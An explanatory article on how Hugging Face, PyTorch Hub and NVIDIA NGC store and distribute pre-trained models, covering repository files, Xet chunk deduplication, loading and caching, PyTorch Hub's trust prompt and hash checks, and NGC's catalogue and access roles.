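# Hugging Face, PyTorch Hub and NVIDIA NGC as distribution channels for pre-trained models

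## What is a model hub, and what does it distribute?

A model hub is a website that stores or indexes trained machine-learning models so that other people can find them and load them into their own software. The largest is Hugging Face, run by a company of the same name. Two others are PyTorch Hub, which belongs to the PyTorch programming library, and NGC, the software catalogue of the chip maker NVIDIA. Hubs do for models roughly what package registries do for ordinary code. Programmers can fetch a library from a registry such as PyPI (for Python) or npm (for JavaScript) with one command, and they can fetch a speech recogniser or a chatbot from a hub with about as little typing. *An Empirical Study of Pre-Trained Model Reuse in the Hugging Face* (Jiang, Synovic and colleagues, 2023) describes the model registry, another name for a hub, as an imitation of the package registry. How closely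 a hub resembles a package registry depends on what it distributes and who runs it.

### The parts of a pre-trained model

A machine-learning model is a very large formula with adjustable numbers, called weights or parameters. During training, a computer runs examples through the formula and adjusts the weights until the results improve. Someone who downloads a pre-trained model gets weights that somebody else has already paid to train.

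Weights cannot be used without code that specifies the order in which to multiply and add them, a design called the architecture. A configuration file supplies its dimensions, such as the number of layers. A language model also needs a tokenizer, which splits text into pieces and gives each piece a number. The numbering must match the one used in training, because any other would turn the model's input into nonsense.

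Models are usually distributed without their architecture code, because libraries such as transformers, which Hugging Face maintains, already contain the common designs. The configuration file names the one to use. New designs are an exception. *An Empirical Study on Remote Code Execution in Machine Learning Model Hosting* (Siddiq, Romel and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of researchers who invent a new way to encode the position of each word. They have to publish their Python code with the weights, or every user would have to write it again. Hugging Face stores a model's files and their history of changes in a folder called a repository. The study found custom code in 36,697 of 2,107,935 repositories. That is only 1.74%, but it includes the Chinese reasoning model DeepSeek-R1, one of the best-known open models.

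Nearly all of the download is weights. Take a language model with 8 billion of them. Publishers commonly store each weight in 16 bits, which is 2 bytes:

8,000,000,000 × 2 bytes = 16,000,000,000 bytes = 16 GB

Rounding each of a model's 8 billion weights to 4 bits, or half a byte, reduces their total size to about 4 GB, which fits in the memory of an ordinary laptop. The rounded copy is called a quantised model, and its answers may be slightly worse. Its file is usually a little over 4 GB because it also holds the scaling factors that the software needs to turn the rounded values back into usable ones. Nobody can review a change to 8 billion weights line by line, as a reviewer can with a change to a software library.

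### Why people download a model instead of training one

The most obvious reason to reuse a model is a lack of computing power to train one. Jiang and colleagues interviewed 12 Hugging Face users for the 2023 study, and three gave this reason. Most of the 12 fine-tuned an existing model, meaning they trained it a little further on data from their own task. *What do we know about Hugging Face?* (2024), a review of the research literature, distinguishes this from ordinary package reuse because people who reuse a model often customise its trained state as well.

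For the interviews, the researchers recruited from the accounts that had published the most models, and each interviewee had contributed between 4 and 2,500. The answers therefore describe busy publishers better than they describe someone who wants a chatbot on a laptop. Only one of the 12 interviewees mentioned quantised models, but this is probably out of date. Hugging Face (2026) reports that individuals and small groups who quantise, adapt and re-upload other people's models now determine a meaningful part of what typical users can run.

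### Hubs, private registries and hosted models

Many companies keep an internal registry for their own models. NVIDIA's *NGC Catalog User Guide* defines NVIDIA's paid version as a secure space where an enterprise stores and shares its own models and software. An internal registry may use the same technology as a public hub, but outsiders cannot upload to it or download from it, so most questions about trusting strangers do not arise.

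A hosted API is a different thing altogether. Here the operator keeps the weights on its own servers, and the user sends a prompt over the internet and gets back an answer. The user never receives the model, cannot inspect or copy it, and loses it when the operator retires it. Someone who has downloaded a 16 GB file can go on running it whatever happens to the hub. (The reverse also holds: a hub that removes a harmful model does not remove it from the machines that already have it.)

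One company may offer public model downloads, private repositories for teams, and access to hosted models. Hugging Face offers all three, selling hosted access as a separate service, but only the public downloads make it a model hub.

### Three designs

Hubs differ most in who can upload models. Jiang, Synovic and colleagues (2022), in *An Empirical Study of Artifacts and Security Risks in the Pre-trained Model*, compared eight hubs and sorted them into three types. Open hubs accept uploads from anyone, "gated" hubs accept them after staff review, and commercial hubs accept them only from their own staff. "Gated" here refers to uploads, whereas a gated model is normally one whose files users can download only after accepting terms or getting approval.

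Hugging Face was the only open hub of the eight. The company began in 2016 with a chatbot, according to The Decoder's *Hugging Face is growing fast, with users creating new AI repositories*. In the hub's early days, researchers often kept trained models on their own machines or shared them through Google Drive links that broke, according to Hugging Face's *huggingface_hub v1.0*. The hub at first held mainly models for the transformers library. In late 2020 the company moved the download code into a separate library so that other software could use it. Each model is kept in a repository that runs on Git, which programmers use to track changes to source code. Anyone with an account can create a repository, and staff don't review it before it goes public. Hugging Face stores the files itself, including the weights.

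PyTorch Hub stores very little. Facebook's PyTorch team launched it on 10 June 2019, and PyTorch (2019) presented it as a remedy for research that others could not reproduce. A publisher adds a small file, hubconf.py, to a GitHub repository. The file defines functions that build the model and load its weights, which may be stored in the same repository or elsewhere online. PyTorch on the user's machine fetches the code from GitHub and runs it. PyTorch Hub has a reviewed list of models, and VentureBeat's *Facebook launches PyTorch Hub for reproducing AI model results* quotes the team as ready to reject low-quality submissions. But the loading function described in PyTorch's *torch.hub* (2025) accepts any GitHub repository with the right file, whether or not its models are on the list. By default, it first asks the user whether to trust the repository. The design is also dated. PyTorch recommends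 attaching weights to a GitHub release if they take up less than 2 GB, and the 8-billion-parameter model above is too big for that even at 4 bits per weight.

NGC is a vendor's catalogue, which NVIDIA launched in October 2017 as a source of containers, or bundles of a program with everything it needs to run (NVIDIA, 2017). *NVIDIA Expands NGC Software Hub with Tools for Data Scientists* (El Hallak, 2019) announced the addition of pre-trained models. NVIDIA's slide deck from the same year, *Simplifying AI Data Science and HPC Workloads with NGC*, describes a further addition, a private registry for enterprise customers. NVIDIA selects the contents, scans them for known vulnerabilities and tests them on its own processors. Much of the catalogue is free to download without an account, but some of it requires a subscription. The 2022 comparison by Jiang and colleagues classed NGC as commercial,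 with uploads restricted to staff. That restriction is slightly too strict a description of the current catalogue, because NVIDIA's guide also names outside software vendors as suppliers.

### Other channels

TensorFlow Hub, Google's counterpart to PyTorch Hub, was the second-largest of the eight hubs in 2022 but no longer exists as a separate site. In March 2023, *TensorFlow Hub ❤️ Kaggle* (Martins, 2023) announced that TensorFlow Hub's 2,300-plus models were available on Kaggle Models, a new hub on Google's data-science competition site. Google's *TensorFlow Hub is moving to Kaggle Models* then announced that the old links would redirect there from 15 November.

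China also has large hubs. Siddiq and colleagues counted 68,736 repositories on ModelScope, which Alibaba backs, and 192,556 on OpenCSG. The OpenCSG count may include many copies, because the site added a feature in 2024 for copying repositories in bulk from other sites. They attribute that summer's jump in new custom-code repositories mainly to such copying.

Ollama, a program for running language models on personal computers, downloads them from its own online library. Container registries can also distribute models, since a container can hold a weights file as well as code. NGC has a container registry alongside its model catalogue.

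### How large Hugging Face is

Düzgün (2026), in *GGUF LLM Models with Hidden Malware on Hugging Face Reached 2400+ Victims*, scanned every public model repository on Hugging Face on 26 November 2026 and counted 3,273,389, about 54 times the 60,904 that Jiang and colleagues found in 2022. The number is still growing fast, up from the 2.96 million given in news.baeke.info's *Open-source AI ecosystem in 2026* (2026), which summarises a Hugging Face report on January to August.

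The best figure for Hugging Face's users comes from NVIDIA, which agreed in September 2026 to buy the company. *NVIDIA to Acquire Hugging Face* (Huang, 2026) reports more than 18 million users and more than 200,000 companies. Hugging Face's own figure for 2025 was 13 million users. Both user figures presumably count registered accounts, but software can download public models without an account.

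NGC and PyTorch Hub are much smaller than Hugging Face. In 2022, NGC had 450 models and PyTorch Hub had 48. Siddiq and colleagues later found 26 repositories on PyTorch Hub, none created between October 2022 and September 2025. One repository can offer several models, so the lower number doesn't necessarily mean that any models were removed.

The number of repositories is a poor measure of use, however. According to the company's spring 2026 figures, about half of the models on Hugging Face have fewer than 200 downloads in total, and the 200 most popular account for 49.6% of all downloads.

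### What a mature package registry provides

Package registries have had longer than model hubs to learn from accidents and attacks. In February 2024, the US government's cybersecurity agency, CISA, and the Open Source Security Foundation published a voluntary security framework for registries such as PyPI and npm (CISA, 2024). *Principles for Package Repository Security* (Cable and Steindler, 2024) grades registries from Level 0, with hardly any safeguards, to Level 3, which it describes as aspirational for smaller ones. Not every registry follows all its recommendations. Six functions, most of them in the framework, matter most for a comparison with model hubs.

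1. Unique names. One name leads to one package. Cable and Steindler also want registries to hinder typosquatting, in which an attacker registers a near-copy of a popular name and waits for someone to mistype.
2. Immutable numbered releases. Once version 2.1.0 is out, its contents never change, and a correction goes out as 2.1.1. A project that worked yesterday with 2.1.0 gets the same files today.
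3. Declared dependencies. Each package lists the other packages it needs, and the installer fetches them. The same lists let an investigator work backwards from a faulty library to the software that relies on it.
4. Integrity checks. The installer computes a hash, a short fingerprint of a file's contents, and refuses the file if the fingerprint differs from the expected one. Cable and Steindler put the ability to install a dependency by its hash at Level 1, among the basics.
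5. Security advisories. When somebody finds a flaw in a package, the registry's website and the installer warn the people who use it. At Level 3, the registry also publishes notices about malicious packages in a standard format that other software can read.
6. Withdrawal. The registry has a rule for taking a release down. Under the framework, nobody else may then reuse the deleted package's name and version number, since an attacker could otherwise slip a different file to everyone who still asks for the old one.

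A hash works on any file, whether it holds code or weights, but release numbers are harder to apply to models. By convention, a library's release number indicates how much has changed, and its maintainer can run tests to find out whether an update breaks anything. Jiang and colleagues pointed out in 2022 that models have no such measure, because a modest change to the training data or method can alter the results drastically. Dependencies are even harder to apply, because a model depends on its training data and often on another model's weights, and an installer does not need to fetch either to run the finished model.

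## What does a Hugging Face repository contain, and how is it downloaded?

Each repository on Hugging Face has its own page on the website and can hold a model, a dataset or a Space, which is a small web application, often a demonstration of a model. Git records each set of changes a publisher saves as a commit, labeled with a 40-character hash. Software that uses a model repository downloads individual files and can skip those it doesn't need, whereas package installers usually download one archive and unpack it.

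### The files in a model repository

The repository of a chat model with 8 billion weights might look like this:

```
.gitattributes
README.md
config.json
generation_config.json
chat_template.jinja
tokenizer.json
tokenizer_config.json
model.safetensors.index.json
model-00001-of-00004.safetensors
model-00002-of-00004.safetensors
model-00003-of-00004.safetensors
model-00004-of-00004.safetensors
```

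README.md is the model card, which people read on the model's page. The website uses metadata at the top of the file, such as the licence and language, for search. The model can run without this file.

Software that loads a model reads config.json first. This small text file gives the model's dimensions, the name of its design and usually the number format of its weights. vLLM's *Integration with Hugging Face* uses the example of Alibaba's Qwen2-7B, whose config.json has an "architectures" field containing the name Qwen2ForCausalLM. (vLLM is a program that serves models to many users at once.) Developers can read config.json without downloading any weights. Modular, a company that makes software for running models, advises them to read all of it because model cards leave out some of the fields.

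tokenizer.json holds the tokenizer's numbered vocabulary and its splitting rules, and tokenizer_config.json holds settings, such as the markers that begin and end a text. The transformers library reads both files, and vLLM loads them through transformers. A vLLM user can also use a tokenizer from a different repository, but this makes sense only if its numbering matches the model's.

The chat template is a small program written in the templating language Jinja. A language model reads one continuous string of text, so it needs markers to show where the user's message stops and the answer should begin. Each family of models learned its own markers in training, and the template inserts them. Older repositories keep the template inside tokenizer_config.json. A model with the wrong template often gives worse answers but still runs, so the mistake is easy to miss.

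The file generation_config.json contains the publisher's default settings for generating text. They include the temperature, which controls how random the choice of each word is, and the marker at which the model should stop. Transformers applies these settings unless the user's code overrides them.

The other files in the listing, apart from .gitattributes, relate to the weights. A safetensors file begins with a description of every tensor (a block of weights) and its position, so a program can read one tensor without scanning the rest. Publishers often split large models into several files, called shards, which software can load in parallel. The index file records which shard holds which tensor. Hugging Face's *Loading models* shows the index of a model of about 29 GB in six shards. According to its "weight_map", the first shard holds the table that converts input tokens into numbers, and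 the sixth holds the output layer. Transformers now splits a model when saving it only if the model is larger than 50 GB. It would save the 16 GB model above as one file with no index, but many repositories date from when the limit was lower.

GGUF packs the weights, settings, tokenizer and usually the chat template into a single file, so llama.cpp, a popular program for running models on personal computers, can run the model without any other files from the repository. Wang, Lan and colleagues (2025), in *Towards Efficient LLM Storage Reduction via Tensor Deduplication and Delta Compression*, found that safetensors and GGUF together took up more than 90% of model storage on Hugging Face. They associate safetensors with training and fine-tuning full-precision weights, and GGUF with running quantised copies.

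### How Hugging Face stores large files

Git suits source code because the files are small and people change a few lines at a time. Cloning a repository, which means copying it with Git, downloads every past version of every file. With weights, that could mean gigabytes of old versions the user may never need, and Hugging Face's *Xet* gives this as a reason for keeping large files out of Git. Git stores the small text files themselves, but for each large file it stores only a pointer, a few lines of text that identify the real file, which is kept in cloud storage such as Amazon S3. The .gitattributes file lists the file types to store this way, and Hugging Face's *Getting Started with Repositories* recommends doing so for anything over 10 MB.

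For years Hugging Face stored large files with Git LFS (Large File Storage), an add-on to Git that replaces each large file in the repository with a small pointer. The pointer contains the file's size and its 64-character SHA-256 hash. Identical files have identical hashes, so the server needs only one copy. But if a publisher changes a single byte, the hash changes and Git LFS treats the result as a new file. The publisher has to upload all of it again, and the server keeps both versions in full.

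In August 2024 Hugging Face bought XetHub, a Seattle startup, to replace Git LFS, according to its *Xet History & Overview*. The new system, Xet, went into service in January 2025. Hugging Face's *Migrating the Hub from Git LFS to Xet* (2025) reports that by July, 500,000 repositories holding 20 petabytes (20 million GB) had moved to it. One account, mradermacher, which publishes quantised copies of other people's models, had 6.1 petabytes in 42,000 repositories. Older software that supports only Git LFS still works, because a Hugging Face server reassembles the file and sends it whole.

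Xet pointers still contain the SHA-256 hash, but the files behind them are stored differently. Xet splits each file into chunks of about 64 KiB (65,536 bytes) and checks which chunks are already stored.

Cutting at exactly every 64 KiB would work badly. If someone inserted 200 bytes near the start of a file, all the later data would move along by 200 bytes, and every later chunk would have different contents. Xet therefore lets the data determine the boundaries. In the procedure set out in Hugging Face's *Content-Defined Chunking Algorithm*, a program reads the file one byte at a time and updates a number h:

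h ← 2h + T[b], keeping only the lowest 64 bits

Here b is the byte just read, and T is a fixed table of 256 random-looking numbers. Each doubling moves older contributions towards the top of h, and after 64 steps they drop out, so h depends only on the last 64 bytes. The program ends a chunk wherever the top 16 bits of h are all zero, which happens about once in 2^16 = 65,536 bytes of random-looking data. Chunks must be at least 8 KiB, except at the end of a file, and at most 128 KiB. After an insertion, the boundaries soon fall at the same points in the data as before, so the remaining chunks match the old ones.

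Suppose that a publisher has a 5 GB GGUF file and corrects one line of the chat template inside it. Hugging Face's *From Files to Chunks* describes a similar one-line edit as a weakness of Git LFS. The file has about 76,000 chunks (5,000,000,000 ÷ 65,536). Hugging Face expects an edit of a few kilobytes to alter "only a handful" of them, even in a 20 GB file. Take five, and assume the worst case, in which all five have the maximum size:

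5 × 131,072 bytes = 655,360 bytes ≈ 0.66 MB

| | Git LFS | Xet |
|---|---|---|
| Data to upload | 5 GB | 0.66 MB |
| Upload time at 100 megabits per second | 6 min 40 s | about 0.05 s |
| Extra space on the servers | 5 GB | 0.66 MB |
| Extra space counted against the publisher's allowance | 5 GB | 5 GB |

The Xet figures leave out a little bookkeeping data and the time that the publisher's computer takes to read and chunk the file. As the last row shows, Hugging Face counts the full size of every version against the storage allowance. It does this because files that belong to different people can share chunks, and it sees no fair way to decide whose allowance a shared chunk should count against.

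The example also assumes that the publisher makes both uploads from the same computer, which keeps a record of the chunks it has sent. Another computer would have to query the server to find out which chunks are already stored, and querying every chunk would put a heavy load on the system. Hugging Face's *Xet Chunk-Level Deduplication Specification* limits these queries to the first chunk of each file and about one in 1,024 of the others. If a chunk matches, the server returns a list of many other stored chunks, encrypted so that the uploading program can recognise only those it already has. A different computer might still miss some matches and upload somewhat more than 0.66 MB.

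Xet groups new chunks into blocks of up to 64 MB. *An introduction to XET, Hugging Face's storage system (part 1)* explains that this avoids a separate request for each chunk, which would be slow because a 1 GB file has about 16,000 of them. When a user downloads a file, the server sends a list of blocks and the range of chunks to take from each. The user's software fetches these ranges in parallel and joins them to rebuild the file. Some chunks are stored more than once. The specification deliberately allows this because a file whose chunks were scattered over very many blocks would be slow to read.

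Xet saves much less on fine-tuned models, which make up most of what Hugging Face stores. Among the language models that Wang and colleagues could classify as base or fine-tuned, fine-tuned models took up 99% of the space. In the examples they examined, fine-tuning changed the weights only slightly. But a 64 KiB chunk holds about 32,000 16-bit weights, and a tiny change to any of them stops the chunk from matching. The researchers' alternative compares a fine-tuned model with its base model bit by bit and compresses the differences, which are mostly zeros. Combined with a search for identical tensors, it cut the storage for a random sample of 1,742 language models by 49.5%.

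### What happens when a program loads a model

One line of Python is enough to download and load a model with the transformers library:

```
model = AutoModelForCausalLM.from_pretrained("Qwen/Qwen2-7B")
```

The text in quotation marks gives the owner and name of the repository. The user could also have specified a revision (a branch, tag or commit hash). The default, according to Hugging Face's *Auto Classes*, is "main", the branch where publishers normally put their latest files.

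The commit that "main" refers to can change, so the library has to look up the current one. An answer in Hugging Face Forums' *Purpose of commit_hash in PreTrainedModel.from_pretrained* (2026) explains that transformers tries to get the commit hash early and uses it in the later steps. The code in RubyDoc.info's *Method*, from a Ruby version of the library, does this by requesting config.json first, because the hash is returned with that file.

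The library then chooses the code that will run the model. The "model_type" field of config.json selects a configuration class, which interprets the other settings. If the field is missing, the library tries to infer the type from the repository's name. The configuration and the task together determine the model class. "CausalLM" in the line above means predicting the next token, so for Qwen2-7B the library picks Qwen2ForCausalLM. If transformers doesn't include a model's design, config.json can point to Python code in the repository, which runs only if the user has set the trust_remote_code option. vLLM uses the "architectures" field to choose from its own list of model classes.

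Transformers then downloads the weights, using safetensors files if they are available and otherwise files in the older pickle format, which can run code when a program opens them. If there is an index, the library reads it and downloads the shards it lists.

Loading used to require enough memory for two copies of the model, since the library first built it with random weights and then replaced them. The library can now build the model's structure without weights and fill in the real ones as it loads them. With `device_map="auto"`, it puts as many weights as fit on the graphics processor, then uses ordinary memory, and finally the disk, which is much slower.

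A separate call, AutoTokenizer.from_pretrained, loads the tokenizer and looks up "main" again. If the publisher changes the repository between the two calls, the user can get a tokenizer from a newer commit than the weights. Passing the same commit hash to both calls prevents this.

### The local cache

Downloaded files go into a cache on the user's computer, with one folder per repository. Hugging Face's *Hub Local Cache* describes the layout in enough detail for other programmers to copy it:

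```
models--Qwen--Qwen2-7B/
    refs/main             the commit hash that "main" last stood for
    blobs/                the files themselves, each named by its hash
    snapshots/<commit>/   links to the files of one commit
```

The links in a snapshot folder have ordinary names, such as config.json, and point to the files in "blobs". A file that stays the same from one commit to the next is therefore stored only once. In Hugging Face's example, the cache holds two commits of a small language model, from before and after its publisher edited the README. Each commit has its own README, but both link to the same 321 MB weights file. On Windows computers that do not allow such links, the cache keeps a full copy for each commit. Repositories do not share files in the cache, so identical weights from two repositories are stored twice.

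When the same line of Python runs again, the library checks which commit "main" now refers to. If the commit hash hasn't changed, it loads the files from disk. The cache also keeps empty marker files for optional files that the repository lacks, so the library doesn't request them every time.

Checking files one by one can still be slow for a repository with many shards. *pypi huggingface-hub 1.22.0*, the release notes for a recent version of Hugging Face's download library, describes changes to the function that downloads whole repositories. The function now saves the list of files in each commit, so repeating a completed download takes one network request instead of one per file. It also now reports an error if it cannot reach Hugging Face and some of the files are missing from the cache. Previously, it returned the incomplete folder without any warning.

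vLLM, llama.cpp and many other programs use the same cache, so a model that one of them has downloaded is available to the others if they can read its format. The cache keeps old commits until the user deletes them.

### How Hugging Face recommends releasing a model

Hugging Face's *Model(s) Release Checklist* recommends giving each set of weights its own repository, even if the sets differ only in size, whereas PyPI keeps all the versions of a library under one name. Each variant of Alibaba's Qwen3-VL, for example, has its own repository. This gives every variant its own page and download count and makes it easier to find in a search. Publishers can group related repositories in a collection.

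The checklist recommends separate repositories for quantised copies too, each with a metadata field naming the original. If a publisher releases an improved model in a new repository, a field on the old model's card can name the successor, and the old page then shows a banner linking to it. Publishers have to fill in these fields themselves, so a superseded model's page shows no banner if its publisher forgot.

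Other recommendations are that publishers prefer safetensors to pickle and, after the release, run their code examples on a clean installation. A demonstration Space should load the model from its repository rather than from a service like Google Drive. Hugging Face leaves most of this to the publisher, who can create a repository without choosing a licence or writing a model card.

### Storage Buckets

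A training run may save many intermediate copies of the weights, called checkpoints, each of which can be as large as the final model. Deleting old checkpoints from a Git repository frees no space, because the version history still contains them.

Hugging Face (2026) introduced Storage Buckets on 10 March for files of this kind. A bucket is a storage folder without version history. Its owner can overwrite a file in place, and according to Hugging Face's *Storage Buckets*, deletion is immediate and permanent. Buckets have no pull requests, which let other users propose changes to a repository, and a README in a bucket is plain text without a model card's functions. Buckets store data in Xet, so consecutive checkpoints can share chunks wherever training left part of the model unchanged. This sharing also lowers the bill for enterprise customers, who pay only for the amount of data left after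 it.

Owners can copy large files from a repository to a bucket almost instantly, because Hugging Face copies only the hashes. Moving a finished model from a bucket to a repository still requires uploading it again, though the company plans to change this.

Hugging Face intends buckets for unfinished work and recommends repositories for publishing. But a bucket can be public, and a model card can link to one, so a publisher can also distribute weights that way. A user who downloads them has no commit hash to record, and if the owner later overwrites the file, the bucket doesn't keep the earlier version.

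## How do PyTorch Hub and NVIDIA NGC distribute models?

A Hugging Face repository holds a model's files, and a library on the user's computer usually supplies the code that runs them. On PyTorch Hub, a publisher distributes the code, which fetches the weights. NGC distributes model files, as Hugging Face does, but NVIDIA also supplies containers with the software that runs the models.

### The hubconf.py file

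The hubconf.py file that a publisher adds to a GitHub repository can be very short. The version below simplifies PyTorch's example, which offers ResNet-18, a small network that classifies images. WEIGHTS_ADDRESS stands for the web address of a weights file.

```
dependencies = ["torch", "torchvision"]

import torch
from torchvision.models import resnet18 as _resnet18

def resnet18(pretrained=False):
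    """ResNet-18, a network that classifies images."""
    model = _resnet18()
    if pretrained:
        weights = torch.hub.load_state_dict_from_url(WEIGHTS_ADDRESS)
        model.load_state_dict(weights)
    return model
```

The function resnet18 is an entry point, so users can call it by name through PyTorch Hub. The text in triple quotation marks is its help message. One hubconf.py can define many entry points. PyTorch omits functions whose names start with an underscore from the list it shows users. Most entry points return a model, but others can return a tokenizer or another tool.

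The "dependencies" line names the Python packages that the code needs. PyTorch checks that each package is present and stops with an error if one is missing. Unlike the dependency list of a package on PyPI, the line doesn't cause anything to be installed and has no place for version numbers. PyTorch also has to run hubconf.py before it can read the list, according to a comment in PyTorch's *Source code for torch.hub*, from version 2.1. So on a computer without torchvision, the example above would fail at its import line, and the user would see Python's ordinary error message instead of PyTorch's.

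### What torch.hub.load does

Users load the model with one line of Python:

```
model = torch.hub.load("pytorch/vision", "resnet18", pretrained=True)
```

The first argument gives the owner and name of the GitHub repository, and the second gives the entry point. PyTorch passes the third on to the entry point. In version 2.1, the call has these steps:

1. PyTorch works out which branch or tag to use. The user can add one after a colon, as in "pytorch/vision:v0.10.0". Otherwise PyTorch uses "main" if it exists and "master" if it doesn't.
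2. It checks whether the user trusts the repository.
3. It looks in the local cache for a copy of that branch or tag. If there is one, it skips to step 6.
4. It fetches the repository's lists of branches and tags from GitHub and checks that the requested one is among them.
5. It downloads the repository's files as a zip archive and unpacks them.
6. It runs hubconf.py, checks the dependencies and finds the entry point.
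7. It calls the entry point, which builds the model, downloads the weights and loads them.

Step 4 is needed because GitHub also serves commits from a fork (a copy of a repository) under the original repository's address. Without this check, a user who loaded "pytorch/vision:" followed by the hash of a stranger's commit could run the stranger's code under PyTorch's name. The check accepts a commit hash only if the commit is the latest on a branch or is marked by a tag, so the user has to turn the check off to load any other commit.

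A user who requests a tag gets that tag's code, but a weights file hosted at a separate web address can still change or disappear. The weights file is normally in pickle format, so it can contain code too.

Transformers checks for a newer commit each time it loads a model, but PyTorch Hub does not. torch.hub.load uses its cached copy of a branch until the user deletes it or sets force_reload=True. According to the PyTorch documentation, this setting also deletes the downloaded weights, but the 2.1 code replaces only the repository's folder. Weights downloaded from a separate address stay in another folder, "checkpoints", and PyTorch continues to use them.

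PyTorch imports the repository's code as if it were an installed package, which can cause conflicts. Many repositories keep their code in a subfolder called "models", and a program that loads two such repositories may fail with an import error. A program also can't load two branches of the same repository in one Python process, so comparing an old version of a model with a new one takes two processes.

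### The reviewed list

To add a model to the reviewed list on the PyTorch website, the publisher opens a pull request in a separate GitHub repository, pytorch/hub, with a short page describing the model. PyTorch says the maintainers may work with the publisher to improve the submission. In 2020, PyTorch promised that an accepted model would appear on the website within 24 hours.

The pull request adds only the description. The code stays in the publisher's repository, where the publisher can change it without another review.

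The list has had little activity in recent years. In May 2025, Ecosyste.ms, a site that tracks open-source projects, recorded that the pytorch/hub repository had last changed on 15 April 2024. The repository had 54 open issues, a count that on GitHub includes unanswered pull requests. PyTorch had not archived it, so publishers could still submit models. The listed models include RoBERTa, a 2019 language model, and YOLOv5, a 2020 object detector. PyTorch still labels the page a beta release more than seven years after its launch.

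PyTorch's developers maintain the loading function more actively than the list. In 2026, they changed how it handles repositories that the user has not approved.

### The trust_repo setting

PyTorch Hub originally ran code from any repository that the user named, without a warning. PyTorch's *torch.hub security improvement*, the change that introduced the trust_repo setting, explains that torch.hub.load assumed the user trusted the repository. The setting arrived in version 1.12 with four possible values:

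| Value | What PyTorch does |
|---|---|
| None | Shows a warning if the repository is not trusted, then runs the code anyway |
| "check" | Asks for confirmation if the repository is not trusted |
| False | Always asks for confirmation |
| True | Adds the repository to the trusted list and runs the code without asking |

The default was None. According to comments in the source code, "check" was to replace it in version 2.0, which came out in March 2023. PyTorch didn't make the change until version 2.11, in March 2026, when it also removed None. Anyone using an older version gets only the warning unless they choose another value.

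In the 2.1 code, PyTorch trusts a repository if it meets any of three conditions. The repository may belong to the GitHub account pytorch or to one of three Meta accounts: facebookresearch, facebookincubator and fairinternal. The user may have approved it before, in which case its owner and name are in a file called "trusted_list". Or the requested branch may already be in the cache. The developers added this last rule to avoid bothering existing users, but it also meant that the old warning appeared only the first time a user requested a branch, because the branch was in the cache after that.

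The new prompt is an improvement because the code no longer runs before the user has answered, but its protection is limited. It shows only the repository's name, so users have to read the code themselves to find out what it does. Their approval also covers all later commits. If an attacker took over the publisher's GitHub account, users who had already approved the repository would get no prompt the next time they downloaded it.

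A developer whose program runs unattended can skip the trust prompt by setting trust_repo=True, according to PyTorch's release notes. The functions that list a repository's entry points and show their help messages have the same setting because they also run hubconf.py. Someone who wants to read about a model before running any of its code can open that file on GitHub instead.

### Hashes in file names

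In PyTorch's example, the ResNet-18 weights are in a file named resnet18-5c106cde.pth, where 5c106cde is the first eight hexadecimal digits of the file's SHA-256 hash.

One reason to include part of a file's hash in its name is to keep names unique. PyTorch saves weights in the "checkpoints" folder under their file name alone. Suppose two publishers both call their file model.pth, and a user has already downloaded the first publisher's file. When the user loads the second publisher's model, PyTorch finds the first file in the folder and tries to load that instead. With part of the hash in each name, the two files would almost certainly have different names.

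PyTorch can also use the hash in a file's name to check the download. It computes the file's hash as the file arrives and rejects the file if the first digits don't match those in the name. It does this only if the code that requests the weights sets check_hash=True, and the default is False. If the name contains no hash, PyTorch skips the check without warning, even with that setting. It also doesn't check a file that is already in the download folder.

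Eight hexadecimal digits are 32 bits, so the number of possible values is:

16^8 = 2^32 = 4,294,967,296

A file damaged in transit would have about a 1 in 4.3 billion chance of passing, so the check is very good at catching accidental damage. It is a poor defence against an attacker who can replace the file on the server. The attacker can add a few spare bytes to the end of a harmful file and try different values for them until the first eight digits of its SHA-256 hash match, which takes about 4.3 billion attempts on average. SHA-256 processes a file from beginning to end, so each attempt only requires rehashing the last few bytes. At 1 billion attempts per second, a rate that one modern graphics processor can exceed, the search takes about four seconds.

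PyTorch allows more than eight digits of the hash in the file name. With all 64, finding another file that matches would be far beyond any computer. Even a full hash wouldn't help if the attacker controlled the GitHub repository, because the attacker could change both the download address and the hash in hubconf.py.

### How NGC organises its catalogue

NGC gives each model an address that ends in a version. NVIDIA's guide to the catalogue uses this example, which downloads a model with NGC's command-line client:

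```
ngc registry model download-version "nvidia/tao/dashcamnet:pruned_onnx_v1.0.5"
```

The first part, "nvidia", is an organisation. NVIDIA's *NGC User Guide* describes organisations as the top level, within which administrators can create teams to control access. Some models belong directly to an organisation, but this one belongs to a team, "tao", named after an NVIDIA training toolkit. The model, DashCamNet, detects vehicles and other objects in dashboard camera video. NVIDIA reserves the "nvidia" name in its container registry, so outsiders can't publish there under the company's name.

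The text after the colon is the version. It can be a plain number, but this one also shows that the model is pruned (made smaller by removing less important weights) and in ONNX, a format that many programs can read. NGC can therefore keep several variants of a model under one name, whereas Hugging Face recommends a separate repository for each. NVIDIA explains that teams keep multiple versions because they train them on different data or with different settings, and no single version suits every use.

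In the guide's example, the client downloads four files totaling 5.24 MB and saves them in a folder. Unlike torch.hub.load, the client doesn't run the model or any code that comes with it. Users can also download the files in a browser or with general-purpose tools such as wget.

A customer can run the model in a container from the same catalogue. NVIDIA's PyTorch container, for example, includes compatible versions of PyTorch and the libraries that connect it to NVIDIA's processors. Its tags give the year and month of release, so 26.01 is the January 2026 release. NVIDIA updates such containers monthly.

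The catalogue also has Helm charts, which are instructions for running containers on a cluster of machines managed by Kubernetes, a widely used program. "Resources" are example scripts, notebooks and documentation. A newer category, skills, contains packages of instructions for AI agents. NVIDIA groups related items into collections. The guide gives the example of a system that detects people in live video. The developer takes a container with video-processing software and a model called PeopleNet, trains the model further on footage from the cameras being used if necessary, and follows the sample code to connect the two.

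### Who can download from NGC

Guests can download most of the catalogue. Registration is free and lets users create an API key, a long password that software uses in place of a login, to download items that require one. Subscribers can also download the software in the products their organisation has paid for. For some items, the publisher has to approve each request.

Some downloads require the user to accept a licence first. One person's acceptance covers the whole organisation, so colleagues who download the same item later may never see the terms.

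Customers with NVIDIA's DGX computers or a subscription to NVIDIA AI Enterprise, the company's business software package, can also have a private registry. NVIDIA's *NGC Private Registry User Guide* describes the roles an administrator can assign. A member with the "Registry Read" role can only download, while a "Registry User" can also upload. Only a "Registry Admin" or an owner of the organisation can delete items, and each organisation can have at most two owners.

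Each member can have up to eight personal API keys, which stop working when the member leaves the organisation. For automated systems, administrators can instead create service keys, which belong to the organisation, and limit what each key can access.

### Model credentials and version history

NGC's model pages can show details that NVIDIA calls credentials. NVIDIA's *Deploy AI Models with Confidence with the New Model Credentials Feature* compares them to a report card. They include the model's accuracy, training dataset, number of epochs (passes through that dataset), batch size (the number of examples processed at a time), weight precision and throughput (how fast the model works).

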